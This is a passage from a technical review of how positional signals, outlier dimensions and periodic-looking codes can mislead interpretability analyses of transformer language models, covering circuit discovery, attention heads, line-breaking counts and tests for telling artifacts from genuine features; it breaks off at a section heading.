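It is less clear that the outliers encode a token's position. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict position and measured each entry's contribution as its value multiplied by its weight in the probe. The outliers ranked highest, but this measure favours large entries. The probe also had no constant term, so it may have used a large, nearly constant entry as a substitute. From the fourth position on, entry 588 was the largest in 99.8 per cent of RoBERTa's position vectors, and a value that nearly all positions share does little to distinguish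 them.

Setting the outliers to zero, which Luo and colleagues call clipping, brought the average similarity of random words close to zero. It also had these effects on three tasks, with the best layer chosen in each case:

| Task | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (accuracy) | 67.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
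| Sentence similarity on the STS-B benchmark (correlation with human ratings × 100) | 58.6 | 63.1 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| Film-review sentiment, with a trained classifier (accuracy) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

The first two tasks rely on cosine similarity, which always includes the outliers. A trained classifier can learn to ignore them, which probably explains why clipping made little difference to the third task. Clipping also made a word's vectors in different sentences more alike, so earlier studies may have overstated how much these models adjust a word's representation to its context.

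Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five dimensions of the token vectors dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied at least 99 per cent of the average similarity between random tokens. These dimensions often responded to the first position or to full stops. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, first tokens had an average similarity to each other above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for other tokens, so comparing texts by their first tokens would have made them all look nearly identical.

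The dominant entries had also led researchers to think that the final layers of these models lose information about word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then agreed better with human judgements in almost every layer, and the final layers did about as well as the middle ones.

Zeroing the dominant entries in the last layer barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. The entries could still matter, because attention may already have used them in earlier layers. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled two outliers in every layer of BERT, and accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent.

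Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of an outlier entry correlated with a token's frequency in the training data, even when they left out the special tokens that BERT puts at the start and end of a text. In RoBERTa, they identified the same two entries, 77 and 588, that Luo and colleagues had traced to position vectors.

Both explanations may be partly right. Position vectors could introduce an outlier, and training could then adjust its size according to word frequency. Neither paper varied frequency and position independently, for example by moving the same words to different places. Word frequency is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in a transformer that processes images.

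These measurements do not apply directly to current models. Most open models now have no position vectors at the input, so their outliers must have another source. But the massive activations at the first token can distort cosine similarity even more. In Llama-2-7B, two vectors with the same massive entries have a similarity above 0.999 even if all their other entries are unrelated. Leaving out the tokens with massive entries removes this distortion. Smaller outliers may still dominate comparisons between the remaining tokens, so each model has to be checked for this.

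## How has position misled circuit analyses?

Researchers find circuits by intervening on a model, which makes them less likely to mistake an unused signal for one that matters than if they used a probe. Position can still mislead them because their results depend on which prompts they compare and how they combine scores from different tokens.

### Scoring a connection

Circuit researchers usually treat a model as a network of attention heads and feedforward blocks. Two components are connected if one reads what the other wrote to the residual stream. To score a connection, a researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", and then on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names. The researcher then repeats the first run but sends the value from the corrupted run along that one connection. If the model's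 score for "Mary" falls relative to its score for "John", the connection matters.

Testing every connection this way is slow, so many researchers use an estimate called edge attribution patching:

score(u → v) ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and z*ᵤ are the outputs of component *u* on the original and corrupted prompts, and *M* is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The gradient ∇ᵥM measures how quickly *M* changes with the input to component *v*. If the corruption moves *u*'s output by 2 units, and *M* falls by 0.3 per unit in that direction, the connection from *u* to *v* scores −0.6.

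### The second name or the repeated name

If every prompt has the same wording as the example, the repeated name is always the second one. A head that attends to the second name, whatever it is, and lowers that name's score will then help the model on every prompt. Patching in the head's output from the corrupted prompt lowers an unrelated name's score, and "John" recovers. The head looks important, so the researcher labels it "suppresses the repeated name". But on "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the head would suppress "Mary", the right answer.

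In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) guarded against positional artifacts by using 15 templates, each with the names in both orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) balances its prompts in the same way.

A fixed template can also hide a positional component. If a head only marks the fourth token as a name, its output is the same on the original and corrupted prompts, because both have a name there. Patching the head then changes nothing, so it scores zero even if later heads depend on it. When Wang and colleagues switched off a head, they replaced its output with an average over prompts from the same template. They did this to preserve grammatical information, but the average also preserves anything else the template fixes, including the positions of the names.

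### Two signals in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced how the smallest GPT-2 finds the indirect object, "Mary", and described a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) pass this information to the end of the prompt. There, "name mover heads" attend to the earlier names and copy them. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", so they copy "Mary".

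The S-inhibition heads do this with a token signal, which identifies the word to avoid, "John", and a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid, where "John" first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. For example, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal unchanged. The table gives the average score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one.

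| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

*P* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the token. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model score the wrong name higher on average, while reversing the token signal alone does not. Describing these heads as carrying the repeated name would leave out the larger part of their effect.

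The position signal is more likely to be relative, something like "the earlier mention is six tokens back", than a count from the start of the text. When Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from prompts with longer openings, which moved both mentions of "John" by the same amount, the difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They did not work out the signal's exact form.

The positional signal comes from the heads that detect the repeated name. Patching those heads with outputs from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts that changed the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8 per cent of that drop.

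### Prompts outside the template

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on prompts in which both names repeat. They added a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and the part where John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The added sentence also makes the prompt longer, so they ran a control in which it mentioned John instead of Mary. The error rate was then 0.4 per cent, which rules out length as the cause.

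Both names are repeated in these prompts, so a rule that discards every repeated name would leave none to choose from, yet the model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a harder case, in which Mary appears three times and John twice. A rule that suppresses the most repeated name would then give the wrong answer, "John". The three-step description therefore summarizes what the circuit does on the original templates, and the model has other information it can use on other prompts.

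*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that templates with different wordings and name orders produce systematically different indirect-object circuits in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Even the same name mover head can carry different internal signals across templates.

Their own results suggest that circuits that look different may do the same thing. They extracted circuits three times from the same kind of data, and in Pythia-1.4b only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three. Yet circuits from one extraction performed about as well on test data from another as on their own. To establish that two templates use different mechanisms, a researcher would have to test each template's circuit on the other template's data.

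### Adding up scores over positions

Automatic methods usually give each connection one score for the whole task. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) explains that standard edge attribution patching sums a connection's scores over all positions and then averages over prompts. The paper instead keeps a separate score for each position.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that the sum can cause. Imagine three connections on a five-token prompt:

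| Connection | Scores at tokens 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, +10, 0, −9, 0 | 1 |
| B | +3, +3, +3, +3, +3 | 15 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, +12 | 12 |

Connection A matters at two tokens, but its effects there are opposite and cancel, so it ranks last. Connection B ranks first, ahead of C, although its effect at any one token is small.

To measure cancellation in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues ranked all connections by their scores summed over positions, once with the signs and once without. The top 1 per cent of the two rankings differed by 17.1 per cent. In a control, rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9 per cent, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. To measure the second error, they ranked connections by the total size of their scores and by their largest score at any position. The top 1 per cent differed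 by 17.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in the control.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at each position and also scores connections between positions. The information an attention head moves from token *j* to token *i* depends on *j*'s key and value and *i*'s query, so PEAP recalculates the head's output with one of these three vectors taken from the corrupted prompt. It then multiplies the change in output by the gradient, as before.

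Prompts of different lengths are a problem for this approach. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the third token is "lasted", but if "Black Plague" replaces "war", the third token is part of the event's name. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and combine scores by span. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet can design the spans and assign tokens to them.

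The spans have to come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues analysed the two name orders of the indirect-object task separately. A single set of spans could cover both orders only by putting both names under one label, which would mix their signals again. GPT-2 was also more accurate when the answer was the first name (92.5 per cent) than when it was the second (87.1 per cent).

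In one task, the model should continue prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Position-aware circuits matched the model on this task about as well as ordinary circuits did, but used orders of magnitude fewer connections. At high accuracy, they were also much smaller on the indirect-object task in both GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B.

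Some of this gain is probably built in, because a method that ignores position has to include a connection at every token even if it matters at only one. Summing within a span can also bring back the original problem. In the year task, Claude at first put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and the smaller circuits were less accurate. When also given information on which tokens influenced GPT-2 most, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human designers had, and the circuits did about as well as theirs.

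### A task with little cancellation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found much less cancellation. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. They scored connections at each position in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they summed the signed scores over positions, only 7 to 13 per cent of the scores' total size cancelled, and 64 to 74 per cent of that total was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

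The two percentages measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose nine connections each have a score of 20 at one position, and a tenth has +12 at one position and −10 at another. The tenth ranks first, with 22, if the signs are ignored, but last, with 2, if they are kept. Yet keeping the signs lowers the total for all ten connections only from 202 to 182, or about 10 per cent. A small overall loss can therefore change which connections a researcher selects.

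The prompts probably matter too. In the copying task, the original and corrupted prompts differ only in the five repeated words, and every position before those words scores exactly zero. That leaves few positions where effects could oppose each other, and one of those positions accounts for most of the total. In the indirect-object task, all three names change, so scores can be nonzero from the first name onwards. The same connection may well help the answer at "Mary" and hurt it at "John".

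The studies also used different models and slightly different versions of the scoring method. Running both measurements on both tasks in a single model would separate these explanations. For now, the evidence suggests that summing over positions is riskier when several positions have different roles in a task than when most of the relevant computation happens at the final token.

The copying result also doesn't rule out positional components. The target is always 15 tokens before the prediction, so a head that copied from that distance regardless of the words would do the same on the corrupted prompt and score zero.

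### Attention weights and repeated text

Researchers often name attention heads after the tokens the heads attend to. If a prompt starts with the subject's name, researchers could label a head a subject tracker when it only uses the first token as an attention sink.

Low attention weights can also matter. In the indirect-object circuit, one head in GPT-2's layer 5 attends most to the start token. Its next-highest weight, on the token after the first "John", is below 0.1. Wang and colleagues still found that this head helps the model choose the right name by influencing which tokens the S-inhibition heads attend to.

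A head that attends by position can also look like an induction head, which continues repeated text. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, an induction head at the next "Harry" attends to "Potter" and raises its score as the next token. Wang and colleagues tested for such heads with 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. The token to copy is always 99 places back, so a head that always attended 99 places back would pass the attention part of the test without matching any tokens.

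Song and Zhong tell the two apart with their split of activations. If *p* is the positional part and *c* is everything else except the overall mean, the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* becomes a sum of four parts:

score(i, j) = pᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWcⱼ + cᵢWpⱼ + cᵢWcⱼ

*W* combines the head's query and key matrices. In the GPT-2 heads they examined, the first part, which involves only position, mostly determined attention to neighbouring tokens. The last part determined attention to identical tokens and to the token that should be copied. They conclude that induction heads match tokens rather than memorise distances. The split is imperfect because *c* also contains any interaction between a word and its position. Still, a head that always attended 99 places back should have shown up in the first part.

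The positional part of the attention score can produce a plausible attention map on its own. In more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads, this part was highest at the current token for over 80 per cent of positions. Because it changes smoothly, nearby tokens also score highly. Attention between neighbouring words is therefore weak evidence that a head has found a grammatical link between them.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

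Some attention heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the previous token. Two of them, 2.2 and 4.11 (layer.head, counting from zero), belong to the indirect-object circuit. The obvious explanation is that these heads look up the model's learned vector for the previous position.

Averaging GPT-2's position vectors in groups of ten tests whether the heads rely on the exact vectors to pick out the previous token. Ten neighbouring tokens then share one vector, so heads that relied on exact vectors could no longer tell which one came just before. The heads' attention hardly changed, and the model's predictions stayed almost the same. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

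The missing information comes from the causal mask, which lets early heads build a new positional signal in the residual stream. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupted head 4.11, even though the original position vectors were still in place.

Head 2.2 uses this signal indirectly. Near the current token, its scores rise with position, but the mask removes all future tokens. The head also gives a low score to any token that resembles the current one, including the current token. At token 50, for example, the scores for tokens 48 to 51 might be 1.1, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.4. The mask removes token 51, which leaves token 49 with the highest score. Head 4.11 then combines the signals from several such heads into a much cleaner pattern.

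Previous-token heads depend partly on content, although their behaviour looks purely positional on an attention map. They give low scores to tokens that match the current one, so when the same word occurs twice in a row, they attend less reliably to the previous token.

Averaging the positional part of the residual stream in groups of ten just before head 2.2 badly damaged its attention, although the same averaging at the input had left it unchanged. Averaging just before head 4.11 did little, because the earlier heads had already identified the previous token. The input test alone could therefore mislead someone into thinking that these heads need only rough information about position.

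### Word pieces in the first layer

Tokenizers often split words, and early layers seem to put the pieces back together, a process called detokenization. An attention head that attends from "iens" to "sap" in "sapiens" might do so because the pieces belong to the same word, or only because "sap" is the previous token. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier studies did not separate these two causes.

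They separated them in GPT-2's first layer, where each input is the sum of a token vector *e* and a position vector *p*. Multiplying out the attention score gives six terms:

score(i, j) = (eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ) / σᵢσⱼ + (b · eⱼ + b · pⱼ) / σⱼ

The vector *b* comes from the query bias, and σ is the factor by which normalisation divides each token's vector. All of these come from the model's weights, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate the terms without choosing any prompts.

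In head 7, the token term eᵢWeⱼ links tokens that belong together. Out of 50,257 tokens, the two that scored highest for "iens" were "sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the highest included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The same head also favours nearby tokens regardless of what they are. The term b · pⱼ rises steadily along most of the text, and pᵢWpⱼ adds a wave that favours nearby positions. The softmax almost entirely suppresses the wave in the final weights, so someone looking only at an attention map would probably miss it.

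Head 7 therefore attends from "iens" to "sap" for both reasons. On web text, its average attention at position 500 was close to what the position terms alone predict. The token preferences don't show up in the average because they differ from word to word. The position terms did not reproduce the attention observed in head 1, because that head's preference for identical tokens dominates.

This calculation works only for models that add position vectors at the input, which excludes models with RoPE or ALiBi. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) instead separates position from content by moving a ten-word window through each text one word at a time. It leaves out words near the ends, so every remaining word appears once at each of the ten positions. It then measures how much each word contributes to the prediction through each layer. In all the models it tested,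 the most recent words contributed most, increasingly so in deeper layers, and words at the start of the window had extra influence in early layers. The words were the same at every position, so typical sentence openings cannot explain either pattern.

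## When is a positional or periodic feature genuine?

Researchers who know about these artifacts can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a positional or periodic signal that the model uses. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the position signal had more than twice the effect of the token signal, so discarding it would have lost most of the explanation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Anthropic's study of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, provides the most detailed example.

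### Counting characters to the end of a line

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to count the characters in the line so far, infer the width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word fits. Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model has to learn all of this from text.

The study's main example is a passage with a line width of 50 characters. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so it does not fit. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

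For a larger test, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The same word then falls at different character counts within the line in different versions, which separates the count from the content.

They found ten sparse features in the early layers that each respond to a range of counts. Two were active on "called", one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for 45 to 65. Together the ten cover the line, with wider ranges at higher counts. Their role became clear only on the rewrapped text. It was hard to see from the passages that activated them, where dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks.

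The researchers also averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six PCA directions account for 95 per cent of their variance. The ten features correspond to points on this curve, and combinations of two or three neighbouring features represent the points between them.

A curve allows an attention head to compare the count with the line width, which the model stores in a similar form at each line break. As a simplified case, put count *i* at angle *iθ* on a circle and width *k* at angle *kθ*. If the head turns the count by a further *εθ*, the attention score is proportional to

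cos((i + ε − k)θ)

The score is highest when the line of text is *ε* characters short of its full width. If the character count and line width lay on straight lines, the score would be their product, which would keep rising as the count grew rather than peak near the end of the text line.

Some of Haiku's heads do something close to this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that the probe directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. One head's query and key matrices raise the maximum to close to 1 and align each count with a slightly larger width. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such alignment. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish them.

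Later layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at identifying line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Changing the count

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the count by deleting the count's subspace in one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they deleted random subspaces of the same size.

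In a second experiment, they returned to the aluminum passage and replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count *c*:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, with a matching change at the previous token. Changing only the six dimensions that represent the count changed whether the model broke the line. They could also control the prediction by replacing the two-dimensional code for the number of characters remaining. Both replacements used a single passage, so they are narrower evidence than the deletion.

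A third test changed the text instead of the activations. Heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they also attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line length. The heads attended to it, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, as expected. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break also tended to reduce the probability of a new one more.

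### Ringing

The character count never repeats within a line, but the model's representation of it looks partly periodic. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart are similar again. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* calls this "ringing" and attributes it to packing a long curve into a few dimensions.

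Its toy model starts with 150 vectors arranged in a ring, each similar only to its near neighbours. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but five dimensions have room for only five directions at right angles. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest waves, each with a sine and a cosine. If the original similarity is confined to very close neighbours, the similarity between vectors *d* steps apart becomes approximately

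[1 + 2 cos(2πd/150) + 2 cos(4πd/150)] / 5

| Steps apart | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 44 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.2 |

The rise at 75 steps is part of a ripple caused by the missing dimensions, not a cycle. A code that repeated every 75 steps would have a similarity of 1 there. In a simulation without PCA, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours, repelled the rest and also settled into a rippled curve.

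Both demonstrations use a closed ring for convenience. Line counts run from 1 to 150 without wrapping around, but the similarities between their measured vectors still ripple. Over the first four layers, the peak in each count's similarity to its neighbours narrows and the ripples beside it grow, as the toy model predicts when the code becomes more precise.

Unlike the waves that PCA can produce from gradual change, ringing also appears in the trained probes and in the features' own directions. It is a real property of the model's vectors, although it doesn't represent anything periodic. It causes faint false matches between counts and widths in the attention heads, but the softmax largely suppresses them.

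### Counts in other models

T-Tech's probes and plots did not show whether other models use their character counts. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the three main directions representing the count sharply increased line-breaking errors at every line width they tried, while deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

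They then trained the model to bring its count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct outputs. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9. The model needs the count, but most of the improvement must have come from other changes during training.

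In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. Early in training, deleting the count subspace had no effect. As the curve formed, the same deletion did more and more damage, and the model began breaking lines accurately at about the same time. The damage therefore probably did not come simply from removing part of the activations.

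The evidence for other ordered quantities is weaker. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three directions, and number size did not form an orderly curve.

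Bassi and Tomar replaced the values along the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token where the quantity was different. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe's accuracy at reading indentation fell by 66.5 percentage points from 94.7 per cent, while doing the same along random directions barely changed it. The experiment shows where the information is, but they acknowledge it doesn't establish that the model's output depends on that information. Some loss of probe accuracy was also to be expected, because they had chosen directions that separate the values.

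The bracket result needs particular caution because the probe was right on at least 99 per cent of its training examples but only 53 to 57 per cent of new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the main direction may do little more than separate depth 0 from the rest.

### Place in a list

A model can also use an item's place in a list to retrieve it. *Shifting Mechanisms* tests this with the Boxes task, in which a prompt assigns 20 objects to lettered boxes and asks where one of them is.

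The method copies activations between two prompts. Suppose the question in the first prompt is about a hat, which is first in the list and in box A. In the second prompt, box B comes first, the hat is in box C, and the question is about an object in box D. The researchers copy activations from the end of the first prompt into the second, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the model answers B, it looked up the first place in the list. If it answers C, it looked up the hat. If it answers A, the copied activations already pointed to that box, and if it answers D, the copying had no effect.

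The researchers applied this test to three models with 665 million parameters and the same training settings. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second restricts half of its layers to the latest 128 tokens, and the third also removes RoPE from the layers with full attention. The researchers also trained probes on the activation at each box's letter to predict either the box's place in the list or the object in the box.

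| Model | Probe for place | Probe for object | Answers by place | Answers by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6% | 56.6% |
| Half the layers restricted | 91.6% | 98.8% | 19.4% | 46.6% |
| RoPE only in restricted layers | 82.7% | 99.4% | 10.0% | 68.6% |

The objects are shuffled between prompts, so neither the place probe nor the object probe can succeed by detecting the other property. Restricting attention made little difference to the place signal, but removing RoPE from the full-attention layers weakened it, and the model used place less often. The object signal stayed intact. Because every entry has the same wording, the place probe may still be detecting position in the whole prompt rather than place in the list. Varying the length of the introduction would separate these two possibilities.

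The pattern was similar in 22 larger models across 29 retrieval tasks. Retrieval by place was the most common of the three methods in all 13 models that use RoPE in every layer. In each of the nine models whose encoding differs between layers, one of the other two methods was more common. This difference between the two groups of models did not hold for every task, and many answers fitted none of the methods.

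The place signal may also help when names are easily confused. In a test with four competing keys that shared two of their four words, the small model with RoPE throughout found the right value 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for the model with RoPE only in restricted layers. When the task was to return several values for one key, the model with RoPE throughout scored 35.0 per cent and the other model scored 80.8 per cent. The design may affect these scores in other ways, so they support the explanation less directly than the copying experiment does.

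### Number cycles in questions about months

Probes can find cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in language models' number vectors, but this doesn't show whether the models use those cycles to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this by changing the cycles inside Llama-3.1-8B. For questions such as "what month is six months after August?", they found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

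They first trained probes on plain sums such as "6+8=". For an answer *n* and a period *T*, the probes predict

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T)

The probes worked for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues then used the probes' directions to alter the model's activations on questions about months, weekdays and hours. In "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the cycles to their values for 6 should produce June. For all three kinds of question, the model assigned more probability to the intended answers, although the probes were trained only on plain addition.

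The researchers had to make the cycles ten times their normal size, which suggests that these directions alone don't control the later calculation. A test on individual neurons avoids this problem. The researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's feedforward neurons, that write to the cycles. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two moved probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as one would expect from losing a cycle of 2.

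The model also arranges the months in a circle, but this cycle of 12 probably does not perform the addition. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the token for the month, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the sum had already formed there in layer 18. The less obvious cycles of 2, 5 and 10 do take part in the addition.

Making the cycles cleaner does not necessarily improve the answers. On months questions with larger numbers, Todd and colleagues copied in sharper cycles from a better-trained version of the model, but accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. This may be because many errors happen after the addition. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from wrongly answered months questions into plain sums, the model gave the correct total 63 per cent of the time. The result may differ in plain arithmetic, since *Language Models Learn Universal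 Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* reports that strengthening the waves can reduce errors.

### A helix in nuclear physics

A real cycle and a merely curved code can occur together, as an example from nuclear physics shows. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, small networks learn to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The main property is binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus apart. PCA of the vectors for these numbers shows a helix, and the paper gives two arguments that the helix is not a phantom oscillation.

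The first argument is that a few PCA components are enough for most of the network's accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a gradual curve that produces phantom waves can also have most of its useful variation in a few components.

A second reason to think the feature is genuine is that its structure is rich. In particular, it separates even from odd numbers, which gradual change cannot produce. The separation also makes physical sense, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, so binding energy depends on whether their numbers are even or odd. Networks with a larger separation predicted unseen nuclei better, although this could be because they had more training data.

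Neither argument shows that the helix itself is cyclic, but the researchers did test whether the network uses it. They fitted a mathematical helix to part of the curve and changed the helix's shape. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies, and widening it sharpened an arc in them. Doubling its frequency made the curve go round twice and produced two arcs instead of one.

The network therefore uses the curve, but the original curve makes only about one turn over the fitted range, so nothing in it repeats. A network trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made roughly comparable predictions with a smooth curve and no helix. The paper suggests that the penalty favours curves that wrap around zero. Unlike the even–odd pattern, which is a genuine cycle of 2, the helix is one useful way to arrange a quantity that is not cyclic.

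### Use, intervention and control

The line-breaking, retrieval and month studies each propose a specific use for the signal, which determines which output should change when the signal is altered. For example, deleting a character count should harm line breaks but have little effect on other predictions. If the researchers had looked only for some drop in performance, almost any large disturbance could have seemed to show that the model uses the signal.

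They then intervene and check whether the model gives the predicted answer: a line break that appears or disappears, the box at the copied place, or June instead of July. Bassi and Tomar's experiment lacks this step because it measures a probe's answers instead of the model's.

Each study also has a control that breaks the usual link between position or number and content. Rewrapping changes the counts at which the same words appear, shuffling moves the same objects to different places, and the probes trained on plain sums had no months in their training data. The dateline researcher from the opening example could meet the first two conditions with news articles alone, but would need other texts to meet the third.

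## How can a positional artifact be told from a content feature?

The dateline researcher cannot determine from news articles alone whether a unit follows position or content, but some useful checks need no new texts. It makes sense to start with calculations on saved activations, then run the model on altered texts, and only then train probes or intervene inside the model.

### Calculations on saved activations

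The simplest test is to plot a unit's mean activation at each position, with a separate curve for each kind of text. If the unit fires on the first 20 tokens of any text, the curves for news, recipes and code will look the same, but if it detects datelines, the news curve will have a bump and the others will be flat. The first token needs its own plot because its massive activations can dwarf those at other positions. For a sparse autoencoder latent, it also helps to plot the projection of the model's activations onto the latent's direction, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did, because that direction may carry positional information even where the latent is zero.

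*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) automates this kind of check with entropy, which measures how evenly a latent's activations are spread. It classes latents as positional if they fire on many different tokens but at few positions. One such latent fired on "Every" in "Every industry has its" and on "Buy" in "Buy Nureflex". Its entropy over tokens was 6.32 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 80 tokens, while an end-of-sentence latent had 1.45 bits, equivalent to fewer than three. However, the examples look like the openings of texts, so the positional latent could be responding to the start of a document rather than to a low position number.

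If a plot or a PCA shows a wave, the next step is to change the window length. In a model with a causal mask, the activation at token 100 is the same whether the text ends at token 200 or token 1,000. A researcher can therefore repeat the analysis on only the first half of the saved activations. If the period halves too, the wave comes from the method, because the activations have not changed. If the period stays the same, this suggests that the wave is in the activations, though it may come from something regular in the text, such as lines of equal length. In BERT-type models, every token attends to the whole text, so the researcher has to run the model again on shorter texts.

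Window length also affects summary figures. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position adds to the prediction of attention scores in a small Llama model. This contribution was steady for texts of up to about 80 tokens, then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the length. On that curve, the positional effect at 768 tokens is less than a third of the effect at 80.

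A wave that is slow compared with the window may reflect only gradual change. To check, the researcher can run the same analysis on simulated data that change just as gradually but have no cycle, such as a random walk. The simulated data have to be as smooth as the real data, because rougher data would make an ordinary slow wave in the real data look unusual.

The number of simulations also limits how small a p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares probes with controls that use 20 permutations and notes that the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 simulations the minimum would be 0.001, but a search through 10,000 units at that threshold would still find about ten waves by chance.

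If a model does better than the simulations, gradual change can't be the explanation, but the model may still lack a usable cycle. Fu and colleagues' LSTM had clear peaks at period 10, yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit from its number embeddings.

### How much of the variation is position?

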